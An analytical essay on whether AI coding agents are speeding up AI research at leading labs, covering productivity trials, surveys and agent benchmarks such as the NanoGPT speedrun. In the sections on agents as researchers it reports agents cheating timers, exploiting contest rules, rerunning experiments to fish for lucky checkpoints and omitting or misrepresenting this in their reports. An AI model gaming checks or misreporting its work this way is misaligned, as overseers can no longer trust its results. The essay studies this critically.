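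Liberty asks whether this private lead grows faster than it spreads. If a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one before rivals catch up with the last, releasing the model doesn't close the gap. OpenAI announced Astra on September 3, 2026. Five days later it published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents had found the solution using a "significantly more capable" model, so rivals that had just got access to Astra were already a generation behind.

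The delay before release may also lengthen. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, points out that a public release takes a lot of work that does not advance AI research, such as building safety filters, arranging legal review and training the model to design slides. As progress speeds up, a delay of the same length also means a larger gap in capability. Safety concerns could delay release further. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports such concerns, drawing on more than two dozen sources. If the companies kept these models private but went on using them for research, rivals would lose both a better coding tool and a better teacher for distillation.

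Patel proposes that a company should not be allowed to use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to the model for at least 90 days. But Patel also thinks it might be sensible for released models to refuse to do frontier AI research. A rival could then buy access to the model and still be unable to use it for that research.

### Larger budgets for agents

Running agents takes compute, so a company with more chips can run more agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the median member of the company's research organisation used more than $600 of agent computation a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside programmers. The user at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* shows how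 fast these budgets have been growing.

Together, the median and 90th-percentile figures imply an average of at least $940 per person per day. At that rate, a lab with 200 researchers would spend about $47 million over 250 working days, roughly what MiniMax paid its entire staff for nine months. OpenAI runs its own models and doesn't pay the public price, so its real cost is unknown. A smaller rival that wants the same model usually pays that price, and part of the money goes to OpenAI.

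Other companies have already run into limits. ITPro reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then capped spending. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford's estimate that AI companies use their own models with "like 10,000x more compute" than the public does. His loose remark compares AI companies with ordinary users, and the difference between OpenAI and another AI developer must be far smaller.

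More agent time does not mean proportionally more research. OpenAI says that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since January 2025, but they also had more compute. Mink notes in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that OpenAI's figures contain no comparison with competitors, and reports the company's estimate that monitoring agents for misbehaviour adds about 20% to the compute they use.

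### Research knowledge kept secret

Large developers also know which methods work at scale and which expensive experiments failed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, was given extensive access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that the company's progress had become about twice as fast. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

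This explanation counts against the compute argument, because if chips alone decided who leads, a rival with fewer of them would gain little from reading about Anthropic's methods. It also means that a leak could erase part of Anthropic's advantage. But companies often protect information without knowing how much it would help a competitor, so the redactions are better evidence of what Anthropic believes than of how large the effect is.

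### How the lead spreads to rivals

Developers have so far had new models to themselves only briefly. OpenAI was running reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models by late July and announced the model in early September, which suggests that its head start lasted weeks or a few months. Large developers have a strong reason to keep releasing models, because sales help pay for their chips. Rivals can then buy access to those models. Liberty cites a report that Meta spends billions of dollars a year on Claude.

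A company that has used a model for months may still get more out of it than a new customer. Mink expects that researchers who have learned how to assign tasks to agents and when to step in will keep a practical advantage after the model is released. Small developers can learn these skills too, and may find it easier to change how they work.

Secret methods also spread when people change jobs. A researcher who remembers that an idea failed at large scale can save a new employer from testing it. Published work spreads further, and Liberty thinks AI techniques spread much faster than the know-how for making advanced chips. Other reasoning models appeared soon after o1, which supports this, although large developers were among those that benefited.

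These replies are stronger against the arguments about secrecy and early access than against the argument about budgets. A small developer that gets the same model on the same day, and hires someone who knows how to use it, still can't afford as many agents as a large developer, or as many experiments for them to run.

### Where the two arguments conflict

The head-start argument holds only if labour matters a great deal. If the compute argument is right that saving labour changes little, a private coding agent shouldn't give OpenAI or Anthropic much of an advantage, so a critic of the claim can't fully rely on both arguments.

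In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important for finding better methods. On that assumption, AI would have to multiply researchers' labour roughly tenfold for a company's overall progress to double. Anthropic staff informally report a labour multiplier of about 12, but such self-reports are weak evidence.

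Under the same assumption, ten times as much labour makes the search for better methods about 3.2 times as fast (the square root of ten), and so does ten times as much experiment compute. Suppose the leader's private tools multiply its labour by ten, while a rival's public tools multiply its labour by five. The leader's better tools then make its search about 1.4 times as fast as the rival's, and having ten times the rival's experiment compute would make it another 3.2 times as fast. Compute matters more than private tools in this example, but the 1.4-fold advantage could still grow if each new model widened the difference in tools.

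If the compute argument is right, the capability gap should track the compute gap, and a rival that obtained as many chips would eventually catch up. If the head-start argument is right, the leaders could pull further ahead even if the compute gap stayed the same. Epoch AI allows for this possibility and calls the leaders' use of AI in their own research a "wildcard". In April 2026 it thought the gains were perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years.

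Which argument fits better may depend on how far automation has gone. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as agents remove other limits, and an episode in August suggests that its researchers already have plenty of uses for spare chips. When new security rules restricted work on Astra, the chips allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved other models' training and experiments onto about 85% of the freed chips.

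## How much labour coding tools save

If coding tools save little labour, public tools don't help small developers much, and private ones give large developers little advantage. Estimates range from a net loss of labour to a thirteenfold saving. Part of this range is due to improvements in the tools, since the lowest estimate dates from early 2025. Much of the rest arises because studies measure different things. Labour uplift is the factor by which AI tools multiply the useful work a person does in a given time, but most studies measure something easier, such as the hours a single task takes or the number of lines of code.

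### From a faster task to a faster job

Suppose a researcher spends four hours of an eight-hour day coding and four hours reading, planning and talking to colleagues. A tool that makes coding four times as fast reduces the coding to one hour. The day's work now takes five hours instead of eight, so the job as a whole is 1.6 times as fast. If coding takes up a share p of the job and becomes s times as fast, the speed-up of the whole job is:

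1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This formula is known as Amdahl's law. The part of the job that the tool doesn't touch sets a ceiling, however fast the coding becomes:

| Coding's share of the job | Coding 4 times as fast | Coding 10 times as fast | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 75% | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4.0 |

The researcher probably won't stop working after five hours, though. If they still code for four hours a day, they will produce code that would have taken sixteen hours without the tool. Together with the four hours of other work, that makes twenty hours' worth of output in an eight-hour day, or 2.5 times as much as before.

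Both 1.6 and 2.5 are correct, but they measure different things. METR (2026) calls 1.6 the uplift on old tasks and 2.5 the uplift on new tasks. The increase in the value of the work should lie between them, provided people divide their time sensibly. The 2.5 figure overstates value because the extra code is mostly code that wasn't worth writing when coding was slower. In one of METR's illustrations, value is the square root of the product of the amount of coding and the amount of other work, which makes the researcher's day twice as valuable.

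METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. For example, a researcher might spend twenty minutes instead of two days building an attractive dashboard for their data that hardly matters to the project.

### What randomised trials found

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, which ran between February and June 2025. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. Each programmer listed real bugs and features to work on, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor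 with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

The programmers reported how long they spent on each task, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for. They had defined the tasks in advance, so AI could not make them look more productive by producing longer code or splitting one change into several, as it could in many earlier studies.

Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. Before starting, they expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts a cut of 38%.

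The result showed that skilled people can lose time with a tool while believing they are saving it, but not that AI slows programmers down in general. These programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards. Fewer than half of the programmers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues checked 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this setting. A researcher writing a short script to compare two small models has less code to understand and usually no strict reviewer, so even the tools of early 2025 may have saved that researcher time.

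METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes what went wrong with the larger trial.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
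| Returning programmers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New programmers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

An 18% cut in time makes a task about 1.2 times as fast. But METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also reduced the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Programmers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

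The trial probably underestimates how much time AI saves, because it lost the people and tasks that stood to gain the most from AI. Some programmers also left tasks unfinished when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, the remaining tasks make working without AI look faster than it was. METR thinks the missing people and tasks are a minority, which limits the bias, but it treats the estimates as a likely lower bound.

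In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated how much the missing data could matter. The saving was 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where the programmer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the programmer who gained most. TFD then assumed that half of the data was missing and that the missing half resembled the best results in the sample, which raised the estimated saving to about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a high figure, but the estimate may still be too low. People may have held back tasks that AI could do in a tenth of the time, and nothing in the sample would resemble those tasks.

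METR's newest trial, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the problem by letting everyone use AI. Participants all had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script (which further trains an existing model) run faster, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

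This is the only one of these trials to use an AI research task, but it was a small pilot. It compared two models with each other, so it doesn't measure how much either helps compared with using no AI. The task suits agents unusually well because a program can immediately measure whether the script has become faster. The trial limited human time, so its result concerns labour and doesn't show how much compute each model used.

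### More code and slightly more software

Individual tasks are only part of a company's work, because someone also has to review, test and release the code. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies the whole process at 718 firms, using data from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. The data cover about 300 million events between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes, project tickets and calendar entries. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare those that had adopted them with those that hadn't yet. The comparison is fair only if the two groups would have developed similarly without the tools.

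After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests (sets of changes sent for review). The older assistants, which suggest code while someone types, had effects of 12% and 5%, too small to distinguish from chance.

Finished work rose much less. Chen and Stratton found no statistically significant increase in completed tickets or projects, and they could rule out an increase of more than 12% from agents. They also found no sign that tickets had become larger. The delay was in review, where reviewers took longer over each change, left more comments and asked for revisions more often.

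These figures are averages across whole firms, including engineers who rarely used the tools. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang compared developers who used AI with those who didn't, and found larger effects. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, coding activity rose by up to 180%, but projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. More apps reached the app stores, without a matching increase in downloads or user reviews.

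Data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers suggest that AI coding tools create other work that takes up some of the time they save. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that by May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but that review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output.

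It is unclear how much of this applies to AI research. A script that one researcher runs twice and deletes needs little review, but an error in the code for a large training run can waste millions of dollars. Review is therefore likely to delay code for final training runs and services for customers more than code for small experiments.

### Counting output inside AI companies

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day into its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code came out in early 2025.

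Anthropic measured the eightfold rise in lines of code, and says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A model may use more lines than a person would for the same task, and people also take on different tasks when code takes less effort to write. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were clearly useful, but they didn't save four years of labour, because Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to them for that long.

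Like the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, Anthropic has found that its people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Claude now reviews every proposed change before it can be merged. Anthropic estimates that this kind of review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service. If automated review works well, the slow human review that held back ordinary firms up to March 2026 may not hold back AI companies for long.

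Hours saved are a better measure than lines of code, but calculating them requires an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. For METR (2026), a researcher collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff, all produced in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each transcript, and the researcher compared that with the time the staff had spent.

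The estimated savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold, depending on the person. The person with the highest figure ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others ran between 1.05 and 1.5. The researcher calls these figures soft upper bounds, for several reasons. Staff's own time estimates were usually lower than the model's. About 47% of one staff member's estimated hours went on changes they wouldn't have made without AI. The transcripts also leave out everything people do without the agent, which for most of the staff is a good part of the day.

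Epoch AI used a similar method on the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It looked at the days on which 41 core contributors worked on changes that were later merged. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of those days included work that would have taken an engineer more than 24 hours without AI. The share was 2% a year earlier and 1% at the end of 2025.

A day's work estimated at more than 24 hours is hard to explain without AI, but on three quarters of the days in the latest quarter, the estimate was under 12 hours, which a hard-working engineer might manage unaided. The three models' estimates also varied widely. On the typical change, the highest was 2.5 times the lowest. Codex is a software product, so the data show how fast OpenAI's engineers build it but provide little evidence about experiments on new models.

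### What researchers report about themselves

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, a model more capable than Opus 4.6. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with it as without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of project people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most Cadillac tasks. Anthropic still expects that the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and because the 2025 trial showed that such estimates can be far off.

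METR (2026) describes the Anthropic poll as a Slack poll. METR ran its own, longer survey between February and April 2026, with 349 respondents who included software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. METR asked them how much faster AI made their tasks and, separately, how much more valuable it made their work. One question about value was how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's.

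The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, but the median gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. This pattern matches the prediction from METR's analysis of old and new tasks and suggests that surveys of speed alone give figures that are too high.

The value figures may also be too high. Looking back, the median respondent put the gain in March 2025 at 1.3-fold, but the programmers in METR's trial were working more slowly with AI at that time. The two groups were different people doing different work, but the trial is a reason to be cautious about such memories. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them,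 and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR tentatively suggests this is because the staff know how wrong such estimates have been, though they may also do different work or have overreacted to the earlier result. People at startups reported higher gains than average, as one would expect if small teams benefit most, but these are perceived gains and may not reflect a difference in output.

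The way a company asks its staff can also push the answers down. In February 2026, Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. One question was whether the model, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, criticised the survey on several points:

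- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so a respondent who saw a 40% risk and one who saw none would have ticked the same box.
- The survey told employees that it was one of the company's main tools for ruling the danger in or out, and asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".
- Five people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them, and reported afterwards that nobody thought the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question.

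METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, but based its conclusion on other evidence. The survey was about replacing a person rather than saving time, so its faults don't directly affect the fourfold figure. They do show that errors in a company survey don't always exaggerate what AI can do.

The highest self-reported uplift for a whole group is an informal figure of about twelvefold, which Anthropic staff attributed to the company's internal models and Cotra cited in November 2026. Cotra explains that with a true tenfold uplift, each researcher would do ten days of work per calendar day, with thinking, reading and talking all ten times as fast. Hiring nine more people per researcher would achieve much less, since a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much done.

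A twelvefold uplift on a person's old tasks is very hard to achieve. By Amdahl's law, everything AI doesn't speed up must fit into less than a twelfth of the original time, or 40 minutes of an eight-hour day, and meetings alone could take longer than that.

However, people could arrive at a twelvefold figure much more easily if they were thinking of their new tasks. A researcher might still spend half of an eight-hour day coding, as before, but now code 23 times as fast with several agents. The four hours of coding would have taken 92 hours by hand, so the whole day's work would have taken 96 hours, or twelve times as long. But the same researcher would finish the old workload only 1.9 times as fast, and the value of the work would rise 4.8-fold under METR's square-root formula.

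Cotra points out that the staff reports fit the roughly tenfold uplift implied by the pace of Anthropic's progress (an inference discussed in "Whether progress at Anthropic and OpenAI has sped up, and why"). Without that support, a twelvefold figure would deserve little weight as a measure of useful work.

For ordinary technical workers in early 2026, METR's range of 1.4 to 2 is the most carefully defined estimate, though it is probably somewhat high. Anthropic's researchers probably gain more because they have better models and larger budgets for running them. It would probably overstate the gain to multiply a twofold gain by the 1.8-fold improvement between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, giving 3.6, because the 1.8 comes from a single task that agents are good at, and most jobs include plenty of other work.

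### How much of AI research is coding

Reliable figures for coding's share of AI research are hard to find. METR asked its survey respondents how they divide their time but did not analyse the answers in its report. The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 said coding took a lot of their time, but their estimates of how much work a tool could save varied widely. If coding took between a quarter and three quarters of a researcher's time before agents arrived, making it four times as fast would make the whole job 1.2 to 2.3 times as fast.

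The share of time spent on coding also falls as the tools improve. A research job might be 50% coding, 30% running and analysing experiments, and 20% deciding what to try. If coding becomes four times as fast, it takes up only 20% of the working day, and running and analysing experiments becomes the largest part, at 48%. A tool that then made coding instantaneous would speed up the job by only another 25%.

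Agents have begun to take over that part too. A coding agent that can run a program and read its error messages can also start an experiment, watch it and plot the results. If this work also becomes four times as fast, the whole job becomes 2.5 times as fast as it was originally, and deciding what to try takes half of the researcher's time. Anthropic similarly reports that Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still much worse at choosing goals, and that its staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue.

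Coding tools reduce the labour in a research project more than they shorten the project, because experiments take time to run. If a researcher spends a day writing the code for an experiment that runs for four days, an agent that cuts the coding to an hour saves most of the labour but shortens the project by less than a fifth. The researcher can use the free time to prepare other experiments if there are chips to run them on.

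## What AI agents achieve as researchers, and at what cost

A coding agent can also run a small research project on its own, including choosing what to try next. This frees nearly all of the researcher's time but uses compute for the agent's reasoning as well as its experiments. Such agents could reduce the labour and increase the compute needed for each advance.

Most tests of agents on AI research can't measure this trade-off. Many have no human comparison, or record only what a person achieved in 8 or 40 hours. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that expresses the costs of human labour, the agent's reasoning and its experiments in dollars, and tried it on a public contest.

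### The expenditure horizon

The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress on the same problem. The agent would make more progress on a smaller budget, and the person would make more on a larger one.

Suppose a person can make a program 1% faster for every $2,500 of their time. An agent makes it 0.8% faster with its first $500, reaches 1.2% at $3,000, and then finds no further improvements. The person would gain only 0.2% with $500, so the agent is far better value at that budget. The person also reaches 1.2% at $3,000, so that amount is the agent's expenditure horizon. With $10,000, the person gains 4%, while the agent is still at 1.2%.

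A sensible buyer would switch from the agent to the person well before the horizon. After the first $500, spending another $2,500 on the agent gains 0.4%, while spending the same amount on the person gains 1%. The agent's first 0.8% would have cost $2,000 in human labour, so a buyer who switches after $500 saves $1,500, half the horizon. METR calls this $1,500 the cost saving. It is closer to the agent's economic value than the horizon is, but harder to estimate from noisy data.

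The horizon exists only while agents' returns diminish faster than people's. If agents kept pace with people at every budget, the two curves would never cross and there would be no horizon. METR notes that if agents kept pace in this way across all frontier AI research, that would meet many definitions of automated AI R&D.

### What people pay for a 1% improvement

METR's test case was the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants train a small language model (124 million parameters) on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs and try to reach a set loss on unseen web text as fast as possible. They can change the model's design, the training method and the code, but not the hardware or the target. Record holders publish their code, and the next contestant builds on it. Training time fell from about 45 minutes when the contest began in May 2024 to less than two minutes by April 2026, after 82 records.

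The model is tiny by current standards, but some of the methods also work on bigger models. Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training, first appeared in the speedrun and is now widely used.

To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two contributors who had set 25 records between them. They estimated that six of those records took about 140 hours in total and made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind each record from the code and the discussion around it. After correcting for the model's underestimates, this method gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

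The true cost is probably higher, because the estimate excludes the published research that contestants drew on and the time they spent thinking about ideas. One of the two contributors put that time at about 500 hours over a year, or 28 hours for each of their 18 records. Including it could double the estimate.

Compute added little to the cost of each record. Each contributor spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records, or about $240 to $320 a record. The average record among the six took 24 hours of work, worth $3,600. One contributor told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." METR therefore left compute out of its estimate of the human cost.

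Early progress was much cheaper, at around $200 per 1% gain up to about record 19, because contestants were mostly bringing in techniques that others had already developed. METR used a language model to estimate that a copied change takes about two hours of work per 1% gain, and an original one about eight times as long. The same difference between copying and finding techniques matters for small developers.

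Since then, the price has stayed near $2,500 per 1% while training time fell by half. That is surprising, since ideas usually get harder to find. The contributors said their tools and intuition had improved while ideas became scarcer, and the two effects seem to have cancelled out. METR doubts the price would stay this steady over a wider range.

### Six agents with 32 GPUs each

METR gave six models one long run each, starting from record 78, which a contestant had set in March 2026 at 85.56 seconds. Each agent had continuous access to 32 H100 GPUs and could run experiments in parallel. METR spent up to about $10,000 per run on the model and GPUs combined, over five days. When an agent said early that it had finished, the software prompted it to continue. METR also had to keep the timer out of the agents' reach, because agents in earlier versions had tried to cheat.

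Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants will get some lucky results. To rule out luck, METR re-ran each apparent improvement more than 40 times. The gains by GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models made real gains, with horizons between $600 and $3,300 (METR's summary rounds the upper figure to $3,000). Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did best.

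The results depend heavily on the human price, so METR also calculated them for a lower and a higher one:

| Model | Speed-up after re-testing | Horizon if people pay $1,000 per 1% | Horizon at $2,500 | Horizon at $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

An entire agent run is worth roughly what it costs if human researchers' progress costs as much as $10,000 per 1% gain. If human progress is cheap, only the agents' first and easiest finds are worth paying for.

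METR asked the speedrun's maintainer to review these two models' work. The maintainer would accept about 70% of their ideas, but the accepted ideas accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds text to the GPUs. GPT-5.5 found the opportunity by timing each step of training, much as a human engineer would.

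Other changes exploited the rules. Opus 4.8, for example, stopped training at the first check where the loss reached the target, which shortened the run without improving the method. Most of the rest were small adjustments to settings, which the maintainer called "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 alone tried about 650 variants. A 1% gain from an agent may therefore be worth less to AI research than a 1% gain from a person, even though both count equally toward the horizon.

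### Saving labour by spending compute

At its horizon of $3,300, Opus 4.8 achieved a speed-up of about 1.3%, which would take a person about 21 hours. Experiments made up roughly 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and the rest was for running the model, which also uses compute. The human contributors used about $300 of compute per record, and the six records they described averaged 1.6% each. In this contest, the agent therefore reduced the labour needed for small gains, but used something like ten times as much compute as a person would have.

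Much of this compute was wasted. METR kept all 32 GPUs available throughout, and the agents ran many experiments that a more efficient setup would probably have avoided. The human contributors mostly tested ideas on a single GPU and moved to eight only for the final runs. If experiments make up 80% of the agent's cost and a better setup cut that portion by three quarters, the $3,300 would fall to about $1,300. That would be good value compared with 21 hours of labour, though the agent would still use several times the compute that a person needs.

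But a cheaper setup wouldn't make the agent find more. Opus 4.8 stopped at about 1.5%, which people could achieve for $3,750, so its horizon could never exceed that amount, no matter how cheap its experiments became. METR concludes that agents working alone have so far had little effect on progress in the speedrun.

The speedrun also suits this way of working because each test is cheap. One training run uses eight GPUs for under 90 seconds, which costs about 40 cents at the $2 per GPU-hour that the SERA team assumed. If each test cost $400 instead, a person who tried 30 ideas would spend $12,000, and an agent that tried 650 would spend $260,000. Some frontier research is cheap to test, such as making a finished model run faster. But developers may not know how well a new pretraining method works on a leading model until they have spent millions of dollars. Unless small experiments predict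 the result well, an agent that needs many attempts at pretraining research is most useful to a developer with a lot of compute.

### The apple-picking model

Even if an agent beats a person on a budget of $1,000, running it twice does not double the gain. METR explains this by comparing the work to picking apples, where agents can reach only the low branches.

Imagine a tree with 100 apples, 20 of them low enough to pick from the ground. An agent picks low apples for $10 each and can't reach the rest. A person with a ladder can pick any apple, but charges $50 for each. With $200, the agent gets all 20 low apples and the person gets four. With $1,000, the person also gets 20, so the agent's horizon is $1,000. With $3,000, the person gets 60 and the agent still gets 20. Adding a second agent of the same kind wouldn't help, because it couldn't reach the remaining apples either.

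In METR's model, an agent's performance relative to people is reduced by earlier agent work but not by earlier human work, since people find easy and hard improvements alike. The speedrun fits the model only loosely, because real agents slow down instead of stopping completely. Still, METR's agents started from record 78, which already included some improvements found by agents, so they had fewer easy gains available than they would have had on purely human code.

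If the model is roughly right, a developer should use agents first and then pay people to do what remains. A more capable agent would find further improvements at low cost that earlier agents couldn't, so the savings would arrive with each new generation of models instead of accumulating steadily from one. A small developer with access to the same agent can make the same gains, but a company with a stronger unreleased model makes the next ones first.

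### Newer models on a second speedrun

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are no longer the best models. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports results for 18 models, including newer ones, on a version of the speedrun where agents improve only the optimiser, the part of the training method that Muon belongs to. The starting score is 3,290 and the human record is 2,600, with lower scores being better. The table shows how much of the gap between these two scores some agents closed.

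| Model | Gap closed in 24 hours | Gap closed by the end | Days | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 | 811 |
| Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 | 292 |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 | not given |
| Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 | 427 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 | 963 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 | 185 |

The 24-hour column is the fairer comparison, because some runs lasted much longer than others. In 24 hours, Fable 5 closed five times as much of the gap as GPT-5.5, which is what we would expect if better models can find harder improvements. Fable 5's returns also diminished quickly. It made half of its progress on the first day, took more than a week to make the other half, and never reached the human record.

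Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google aren't the only developers whose models are useful for this kind of work.

These results warrant caution. Prime Intellect sells compute, so it gains if people believe that long agent runs are worthwhile. The comparison also omits dollar costs, which an expenditure horizon requires. Models may also have memorised some of the published human solutions. This happened when METR started agents from record 12, set in November 2024. One model wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements", and METR discarded those runs as evidence. It found no sign that any model could recall the records after number 78.

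### Rediscovering a recent method

In a speedrun, people have already chosen the problem and defined success. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI, in which agents had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-designed method in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

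On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduces the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, although their working notes showed that they recognised the problem. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both reports also presented old ideas as new. Someone therefore has to check every result, which uses up some of the labour the agent saves. Speedrun results need similar checking, but a few dollars' worth of repeat runs can expose a lucky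 time, whereas it takes an expert to notice that an idea is old.

The results cast more doubt on the idea that agents will help small developers copy published methods. While Epoch AI was finishing the work, newer models came out that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without reporting it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and stopped after several failed experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these agents matched the original result, so knowing the method was not enough to reproduce its full benefit. A person working with the agent might have noticed what was going wrong, and a test of one method can't show how often such failures occur.

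*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on two research questions that people had already answered but not yet published, so the agents couldn't have remembered the answers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had answered the questions rejected both results. Two questions is a very small sample, and those researchers may have favoured their own approach. Still, the outcome resembles Epoch AI's, in that the agents could carry a project from start to finish but did not produce research that experts accepted.

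### Longer tasks and weaker judgement

Models have kept improving since these tests. On 20 November, METR published an update on newer models (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

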